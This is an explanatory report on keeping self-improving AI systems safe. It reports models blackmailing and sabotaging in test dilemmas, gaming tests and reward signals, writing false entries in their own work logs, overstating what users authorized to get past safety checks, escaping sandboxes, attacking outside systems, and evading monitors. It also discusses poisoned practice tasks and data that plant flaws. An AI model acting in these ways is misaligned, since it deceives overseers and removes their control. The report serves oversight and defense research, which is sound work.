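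To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues examined models from Absolute Zero, in which a model invents tasks and a computer checks the answers. All of the models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two models with seven billion weights and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Some of the Absolute Zero models were base models, which had not had the usual post-training and so had less safety to lose. A computer-use agent, however, at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but did neither after training itself on increasingly difficult tasks. This looks like the catastrophic forgetting seen in SEAL, except that the agent lost safe behavior rather than factual knowledge.

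The damage can also occur while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B repair software faults for three rounds and store the strategies it had learned. They then gave it harmful programming requests, with those notes in its prompt. In a separate experiment, an optimizer rearranged the steps in which a group of agents wrote code. The table also includes the effect of adding an instruction, which told the coding agent to treat its memories as references only and told the group to pay attention to safety:

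| | Before | After self-improvement | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow generated three answers and selected the best, but for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most harmful. The change looked safe, so a person reviewing it would probably have approved it.

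One of the experiments contradicts the assumption of a steady 1% loss per round. A customer-service agent with a memory went through 100 simulated conversations, with a safety test after every ten. Its behavior was stable until the test after the 60th conversation, when it got much worse. Shortly before that test, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the shape of the collapse is uncertain. But if a single event can undo a safeguard, a long record of good results is weaker evidence than it seems that the safeguard will last.

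Agents that collect tools from the internet can also take in malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most careful of six models refused 7% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to assess each project's safety first raised this to 69%. In the other cases, the fixes recovered only part of what the systems had lost. For example, a short round of safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%.

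### When an old test result keeps a bad version running

A version can also become unsafe without changing if the conditions around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that must check whether an action is permitted before taking it. Language models repeatedly rewrote these programs to make them more efficient. One natural way to do this is to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when the permission's version number changes. Programs that did this passed every test. After four rounds, the researchers added a rule that let someone higher up withdraw a permission without changing its version number. A program using the stored result then kept acting after its permission had been withdrawn.

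Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 took unauthorized actions under the new rule. The unoptimized program was always correct because it asked each time. Programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had optimized tended to fail by not doing work that was allowed, and those Qwen3 Coder had optimized stayed correct. The optimization was sensible when GPT-5.6 Sol made it, and no test of the old version could have caught the fault because the rule that exposed it didn't exist yet.

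The unsafe programs also stayed in use for a surprisingly long time. In 48 runs, the researchers used the archive and scoring components of existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, and gave the programs new tests after the change. In 22 of the runs, the loop still selected an unsafe program at the end of 100 rounds, although each of those archives also contained a correct one. The unsafe program had earned a high score under the old rule, and the loop had no instruction to discard old scores. In a separate comparison, the researchers updated the old scores after round 20 and continued the search to round 60. All 48 runs ended with correct programs, although tests with new combinations of events still found unauthorized actions in three of them.

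Rechecking only the program that the loop would edit next did not reduce the number of unsafe programs in use at the end. Rechecking the program that was about to run removed all of them on the original tests.

Many loops keep the current version unless a new one passes, which causes a similar problem when the current version is faulty. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and had a model propose two repairs for each. Both repairs failed for 6 programs with GPT-5.6 Sol and for 8 with Sonnet 4.5. In these cases, the usual rule left the faulty program running, while returning to the original program made every case safe.

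Repairs also went better when models started from the original program instead of the faulty version. In one comparison, three other models spent six rounds trying to repair the same 42 programs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the faulty version, compared with one when they had edited the original. Models editing a faulty program apparently tend to repeat the assumption that caused the fault, though the size of this effect varied a lot between models.

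Loops that ran the full set of tests every round, or went back to the latest version that still passed, still improved. They ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting testing. These remedies depend on a correct original and reliable tests, which the researchers had by design. The shop could keep its original scaffold at almost no cost. A developer could likewise keep the previous model's weights, but going back to them would lose whatever the successor had gained, and the developer would also need a test that could detect the fault.

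### Contaminated practice tasks

Someone with bad intentions can also supply the practice tasks. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a sabotaged compiler. A compiler is a program that turns readable source code into a program a computer can run. Thompson's compiler inserted a hidden flaw into other programs, and it copied the sabotage into any new compiler built with it, even if the new compiler's source code was clean. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, asked whether an agent that writes its own next version could pass on a flaw in a similar way.

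Researchers gave three systems (the Self-Improving Coding Agent, hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine) programming tasks that an agent could pass only by switching off a standard security check. They then gave the evolved agents 10 ordinary tasks, three times each, where the check should have stayed on. The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the hyperagents switched it off in all 30 solutions. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the tasks never switched it off.

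The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to contaminate. Its designers had told it to propose general improvements instead of ones that suit particular tasks, and the attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno weakened that instruction. Even then, it worked with Qwen3.5 but not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it worked with Sonnet 4.5 in both of the other systems. A model's safety in one scaffold is thus poor evidence of its safety in another, so safety results for an agent may no longer apply after it rewrites its scaffold.

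Review by other models offered little protection. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a committee of three language-model judges approved the harmful change. In one run, the agent that was rewriting the system called the change a "security anti-pattern" and proposed to limit it, but the committee only asked for simpler wording, and the change remained. Roesner and Kohno then added a judge that reviewed only security. In the first round, it approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. It objected in the second round, and the agent then wrote safe code.

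Once the habit was in place, ordinary practice didn't remove it. Roesner and Kohno let one contaminated agent from each system continue to evolve on other tasks and counted the insecure solutions out of 30:

| Further practice | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks | 27 | 30 | 30 |
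| Tasks aimed at this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only practice designed by someone who already knew the flaw made much difference, and only the hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. It remained in some form in the other two systems. Clean tasks have no effect because the flaw doesn't lower scores on them, so the loop gets no signal to change anything.

These results come from one or two runs per condition, and every task in the contaminated set pushed toward the same flaw. It is still unknown whether a few bad tasks among thousands of good ones would have the same effect. A person could also have found these flaws by reading the scaffold, where the instruction was written in plain English.

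### Traits that pass through training data

Weights can't be read that way, so a system that trains its successor needs to be able to trust the training data. A developer can have people or models screen the data for harmful content, but some traits seem to pass through data that has no visible connection with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment's design. A "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers alone. The student then sometimes names cats as its favorite animal and writes about them with enthusiasm.

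Cloud and colleagues found that a student model could pick up a teacher model's trait from data that showed no sign of it, but generally only when both started from the same model. Their explanation was that the trait slightly shifts all of the teacher's output, and that a student with nearly the same weights moves in the same direction when it learns to imitate that output. This would make the effect fairly unlikely when an outsider trains a small open-weight model on a large model's answers, but a real risk when a model writes training data for an updated version of itself. An unwanted trait could then reach every later generation without showing up in the data.

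The effect may be narrower than it first appeared. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that saves resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of additions to them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method. If the attribution is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers who adjust all the weights.

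Screening can fail regardless of how this dispute is resolved. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that Claude, given enough attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

### Whether alignment training generalizes

If each round can damage safeguards in ways that no test covers, a developer would want training that makes a model behave well in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues compared several such training methods. Their tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could further its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action 22% of the time.

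They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values and reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But a broader automated audit found no less misbehavior than before, so the lower rate overstated the improvement. Similarly, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

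The best data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice and gets a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues improved results further with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave and why) and stories about AIs that behave admirably. These reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents like these influence what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values if they had first been trained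 on different descriptions of how they should behave.

The advice experiment is also a small case of self-improvement in alignment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, revised its own answers with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and was then trained on them. The rate of misbehavior was about 1% with the revision step and 19% without it. A model with a known fault had produced the data that largely removed the fault, so a self-improvement loop doesn't have to lose a little alignment in every round. However, the process relied on a constitution that people had written and the model could not change.

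It is less certain whether the gains last. Kutasov and colleagues further trained several versions of a small Claude model with rewards, and the versions that started out better stayed better. But that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it was the kind least likely to undo the gains. A loop aimed at higher scores in programming or research would be a much harder test. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements from its automated alignment research survive long training on other tasks.

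Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more cautious in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, but Claude models had still attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The methods clearly work on the dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues measured, but the later incidents came from agents on long technical tasks, the work a self-improving system would mostly do.

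## Overseeing and containing a system that changes itself

Training doesn't yet guarantee good behavior on long technical tasks, so an overseer also has to control from outside which parts of the system may change and what each version can access. The owner of a fixed program can make most of these decisions once, before putting it into use, but they come up again in every round when a program changes itself.

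Suppose that one night the shop's agent proposes a new version of itself. The new version searches the error logs faster. It also reruns any test that fails, in case the failure was a fluke. Someone then has to decide:

1. whether the agent may make changes of this kind at all;
2. what evidence the new version needs before it replaces the old one;
3. who controls the tests that produce the evidence;
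4. how to bring the old version back if the new one turns out to be worse;
5. which machines, how much money and what network access the new version gets.

### Authorizing changes

If the agent proposes 100 changes a day and a person needs 15 minutes to understand each one, reviewing them all takes 25 hours of work a day, which is more than three full-time reviewers can do. A better version of the agent might propose 200 changes the next day.

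A second model can help review changes, but it will miss some problems too. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, all of which its engineers had missed, and estimated that having Claude automatically review every change would have caught about a third of them.

Reviewers can save time by reading only the changes that could weaken later oversight. The shop could let the faster log search through on automatic checks alone, and hold back for human review any change to the tests, the permissions, the logs or the procedure for proposing changes. If 5 changes in 100 are held back, the review takes 75 minutes. An ordinary program outside the agent's control can sort the changes by which files they touch. It would still let some harmful changes through, such as a speed improvement that reuses old permission results.

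The agent's own description of a change is a poor basis for sorting that change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the model occasionally worked around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. All of this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. These incidents are still a good reason to get approvals directly from the person who gives them, through a channel the agent can't write to.

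Sometimes production has to stop until the reviewers catch up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such pause. By spring 2026, the company was making training environments, the practice tasks and scoring programs that a model learns from, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat. It also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Adding a human reviewer may therefore help less than expected, especially if most of the warnings that person sees are false.

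### Evidence for each new version

No test fully reproduces the conditions of real use. OpenAI therefore recommends following tests with limited, monitored use, and keeping the ability to pause or roll back. The shop, for example, could start by switching one of its twenty copies to the new version while the others keep the old one.

Staged adoption works well for common faults but takes a long time to catch rare ones. If a new version deletes customer data in one job out of 1,000, a trial of 100 jobs has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 jobs, or a month at 100 jobs a day. For a fault that occurs in one job out of 10,000, as rare as the ones in Fable 5.1, it takes about 30,000 jobs.

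A month-long trial is reasonable for a program that will then run unchanged for years. With a new version every night, the loop would be 30 versions ahead before the first trial ended. The shop can test a month's changes together in one version, but this slows the loop and makes it harder to tell which change was responsible if the trial goes badly. The problem is much smaller for a developer with millions of jobs a day, although a serious rare fault could still do real damage during the trial.

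An assessment can also prove too generous. In June, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models to be "very low". In September it changed this to "low", because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The new model wasn't clearly worse, and it did slightly better than Mythos 5 in the company's automated audit. A self-improving system that relied on the June rating could have adopted dozens of versions before the rating was corrected.

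### An evaluator outside the loop

The shop's new version reruns failed tests, which lowers the standard for passing even though the change looks harmless. A repair that passes a test half the time has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two tries, so the agent's score would rise even if its repairs stayed the same. Pu and colleagues warn more generally that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only reflect a change in what is being measured.

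The usual safeguard is to separate the evaluator from the system. The tests and scoring program are kept on another machine, and the agent can submit a version and receive a score but can't read or edit the tests or the program. AIDE² came close to this design with its private data, but its agent could still alter how one private scoring program behaved.

An evaluator that is separate from the system it judges can still be wrong. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes a program, written by the researchers to score software repairs, that wrongly rejected 23 of 50 repairs known to be correct, for five different reasons. The researchers found these errors only because they tested the program before using it. An owner can run a similar test regularly by mixing versions known to be good or bad with the ones being evaluated and checking whether the evaluator can tell the good from the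 bad.

If the evaluator is a language model, it may have the same weaknesses as the system it judges. In the same paper, 30 agents that ran on two Claude models with slightly different prompts attempted 55 programming tasks. On 23 of the tasks, most agents failed, and on some, all 30 failed. The test measured how well agents solve tasks, not how well they judge solutions, and the paper calls it close to the weakest possible test of diversity. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a copy with a new prompt to notice what the original missed. A model from another developer, a simple rule or a person is more likely to make different mistakes.

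A monitor can also lose its value when the system trains against it. If the shop's agent gets a lower reward whenever a monitor flags its output, it may learn to behave better, or it may learn which wording avoids being flagged. Anthropic therefore adapted the monitor it uses during training to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. The company also avoids training on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that could teach the model to hide its real reasons. It nevertheless found that configuration errors had caused some training runs to do so. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A monitor that works on one version might therefore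 fail on the next.

A bad evaluator can make the system more dangerous, as well as select the wrong version. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not go nearly as far. Containing the system therefore includes checking its practice tasks, and if a loop writes its own tasks, someone outside the loop needs to check them.

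### Auditing the scaffold as well as the model

Companies mostly repeat their safety assessments after training events, such as a finished round of post-training or a large increase in compute. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, published in September 2026, argues that an agent might gain new abilities between assessments by rewriting its tools, without any change to its weights that would prompt a new assessment.

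The argument assumes a quality score that can't exceed 1. If the first version scores 0.6, later improvements can add at most 0.4 in total, so they must eventually shrink. If the model's weights are frozen, the ceiling is lower, at the best result the model could get with any scaffold it can build. But nobody knows where that ceiling is, and progress toward it may be uneven. In the paper's example, an agent writes and keeps a script for running tests in isolation, which lets it check repairs in later rounds that it couldn't check before. A system with frozen weights must therefore level off eventually, but it could still improve suddenly in the near term.

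To see whether current agents level off, the researchers had agents attempt the 55 programming tasks in four rounds. They measured how much each further round added to the best score so far:

| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

They also examined 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of changed code declined as the session went on.

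Both results fit the theory but don't test it. In the programming tasks, an agent stopped once it had succeeded, so only the hard tasks contributed to later rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, which suggests that editing often simply starts with large changes and ends with small ones. Most importantly, the scaffold never grew in any of these tests, so they can't show what happens when it does.

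The paper proposes an experiment to test whether checking a model alone misses what it can do with a scaffold, but doesn't run it. One model would attempt the same tasks with four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. If the model solved no additional tasks with the richer scaffolds, however often it tried, then checking the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks.

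The paper's advice has better support than its theory. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from solving 20% of its tasks to solving 50% with the same weights, and the security flaw in Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents was in the scaffold. An assessment of the model alone would have missed both. It is harder to say how often to repeat an assessment, because a company may change its scaffolds many times a day. The paper suggests monitoring whether a scaffold is expanding itself, which would mean a new assessment when an agent gives itself a new tool but not when it rewords a prompt. By the paper's own account, this rule will cause false alarms, since a scaffold can grow without the system getting much better.

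### Going back to an earlier version

In February 2026, Anthropic reversed part of the training run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to raise a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training, resumed from weights it had saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the environments that had encouraged it.

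This worked because Anthropic noticed the problem within days, had kept the earlier weights, and could still change the environments. In a self-improving system, a faulty version may also have written notes, tools and training data before anyone notices. Suppose version 12 of the shop's agent is faulty and the owner finds out at version 20. The owner can easily restore version 11, but it may pick up the same fault if it reads the shared notes that version 12 wrote. The owner therefore needs a record of what each version produced and which later versions used it. Without that record, the only safe choice is to discard everything produced since version 11.

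The agent shouldn't be able to edit that record. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents added false entries to the records of their own work, although there was no sign that they could erase earlier ones. Keeping the log on a separate machine that allows new entries but no changes protects the old entries. It can't guarantee that new ones are true, so the scaffold or the machine should record what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's report. The system also shouldn't be allowed to change the procedures for auditing and rollback, even if it could make them faster.

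### Machines, money and network access

A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit what the group can spend. If the shop gives every agent $10 and allows each one to start two more with the same allowance, ten further generations bring the total to 2,047 agents and $20,470. The limit has to cover the whole group, and the company that supplies the machines or processes the payments has to enforce it, because an agent might try to get around a budget that is only written in its prompt.

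The same is true of network access. Anthropic found in July that its cybersecurity tests had relied mostly on the configuration of the test environment for protection. When a partner's environment was accidentally left open to the internet, nothing else stopped the models. They had also been told that they had no internet access, which may have made the real systems they found look like part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants prompts to forbid access instead of claiming that there is none. But a better prompt wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic later changed one of the transcripts to give Claude Mythos 5 clearer signs that the situation was real, and the model still went on the offensive.

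Isolation from the internet therefore can't depend on what a model believes. For tests of hacking ability, Anthropic recommends a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, with the access keys stored elsewhere. Before the real test, the tester should have the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access, and should confirm that the task has a solution. The escape test should be repeated for every new model, because a new model may escape a sandbox that contained the previous one. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

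The weights need the strictest protection, because a copy outside the developer's machines is also outside all of the developer's other controls. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Weights are harder to protect when a system trains its own successor, because some part of the training process has to read the old weights and write the new ones. A separate service could do this at the system's request, so that the system never handles the files itself.

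Even with these limits, stopping one instance leaves the others running, and any of them may be able to start replacements. The owner needs a list of every running copy and a way to stop them together. One option is to give each copy a permission that expires after an hour unless a central service renews it. If the owner stops the renewals, every copy loses access within an hour, even those missing from the list. This works only for copies that depend on the owner's service. An open-weight model on a stranger's computer can run without renewal, so its spread has to be prevented before it gets there.

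### Changes after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Within its research clusters, it also stopped its leading models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed each job before allowing it to resume. In mid-August, OpenAI was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training with rewards) while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

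OpenAI's new monitoring covers a model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules apply to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models.

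The important change in the new rule is that staff should pause when they aren't sure. In June, an alert had reached OpenAI's staff about the test that led to the attack, and they let the test continue. An hour's delay would also have been short enough to interrupt a break-in that took most of a day. But the rule depends on people judging alarms correctly under time pressure, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed real problems even though they had no such deadline.

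When a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. It searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find configuration errors that models had used.

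Some of this work had started before the incidents. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. This effort did not cover tests run by outside partners, and for most internal tests Anthropic checked only a sample of the records afterwards. A company can protect its main systems well and still have an incident in an area it considers less important.

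These accounts of the new safeguards come from the companies themselves, whereas outside reviewers were more involved in explaining what had gone wrong. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the agents' behavior. Anthropic said it also planned to work with METR on an independent review. A similar review of the new controls would be more useful than a review of past failures for deciding whether to restart a large training run, particularly if the reviewers could test the controls and not just read about them.

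### When a customer asks a public model

The developer of a rented model can also oversee its use, by refusing to supply the work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with "frontier LLM development", or making leading language models. The system card's examples are systems for pre-training, software that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic wrote that it worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards.

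At first, Fable 5 would have answered requests about AI development less effectively without telling the customer, whereas it openly handed blocked cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which mentions changing the customer's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected the AI development measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

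Many researchers objected to the secrecy. Fortune (2026) described the basic complaint that people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them that it won't. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called any model misaligned if it becomes less capable without notifying its user. Secret restrictions would also have made evaluations of self-improving systems less reliable. If the shop's agent ran on Fable 5 and a new version of the agent did badly, the owner couldn't have told whether that version was worse or the developer had weakened Fable 5 during the test.

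Anthropic gave in within two days. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. It called choosing the hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff and apologized. From then on, blocked requests went visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and programs that used the model directly received a reason for the refusal.

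Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, had a different objection, which visibility doesn't address. He argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while denying it to others, so AI would keep advancing and the gap in power would grow. He said a lab that wanted to slow down recursive self-improvement should instead stop using its top model for such work and let everyone else use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote, though he added that he would rather open up self-improvement than slow it down.

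That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company in second place could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. Howard's point about power is stronger. In November, Anthropic told investors that Mythos had got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, work that used to take dozens of engineers months. Anthropic's customers can't use Fable for some tasks, including writing such software for some less common chips. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that part of the motive may be competitive but considers it legitimate for a company not to help its rivals. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimize their chips. Neither reason addresses Howard's request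 for a limit on Anthropic itself.

The restriction is still in force. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists it for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and blocked requests about AI development now go to Claude Opus 5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent could trigger one by opening a paper on distributed training. If customers turn off the automatic switch, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. They pay for requests in this category even if Claude blocks them before answering. Anthropic says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

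The restriction changes little for the shop's owner. It doesn't cover rewriting an agent's prompts and tools, and Fable 5.1 could evidently still post-train small models, since it did so on PostTrainBench. Opus 5 did nearly as well there in its better scaffold. The restriction could slow a rival that is building systems for a very large training run, but only until the weaker model that answers in Fable's place can do that work too. It doesn't affect anyone who uses an open-weight model.

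## Company thresholds, laws and proposals to slow down

Jeremy Howard wanted Anthropic to limit its own use of its best model for AI research. The nearest thing to such a limit at the leading companies is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. The table compares the thresholds for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025:

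| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Models could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Acceleration | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress is substantially faster than in the past |
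| Evidence | Benchmark index, internal indicators, staff surveys | Automated tests and expert studies, which an internal safety group reviews | Regular tests with early-warning levels |
| What follows | Stronger safeguards as a goal, outside review in some cases, delay only in certain competitive situations | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Tighter security for the weights and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

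OpenAI promises the strictest response, but its threshold is the hardest to reach. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup. OpenAI also has a lower level, at which a model helps researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. This level requires tighter security but not a halt. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

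According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds as not reached. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027. Anthropic is much closer to its own threshold and has published more about how close it is.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Anthropic uses "double the rate of progress" to mean making as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the old pace. If training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress would require an 81-fold gain in one year, far more than doubling the researchers' output would bring.

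The new pace must be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect. It must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has had trouble settling on this definition. It adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and changed the wording in February, April and July 2026. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification.

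The July change covers a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the company's progress, but help from AI made up the loss. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. That is sensible if the aim is to detect a runaway loop. But half of the company's progress would come from AI, which is a good reason for closer oversight even if no such loop exists.

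The new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the assessment date for Anthropic's next risk report. It probably didn't affect the result, because the company's pace was rising rather than constant. But the threshold had changed three times in five months, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to it.

### From "very low" risk to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

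METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all sixteen had answered "no", and Anthropic had picked them at random, as many as

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. METR's other main criticism was that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, but on the basis of later evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. From the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

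By August, the public version of a new Anthropic report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

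The public could not check the estimate by testing the models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not plan to release. Anthropic was not slowing development in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that this model had not undergone the full set of pre-release tests, and that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer showed improvements.

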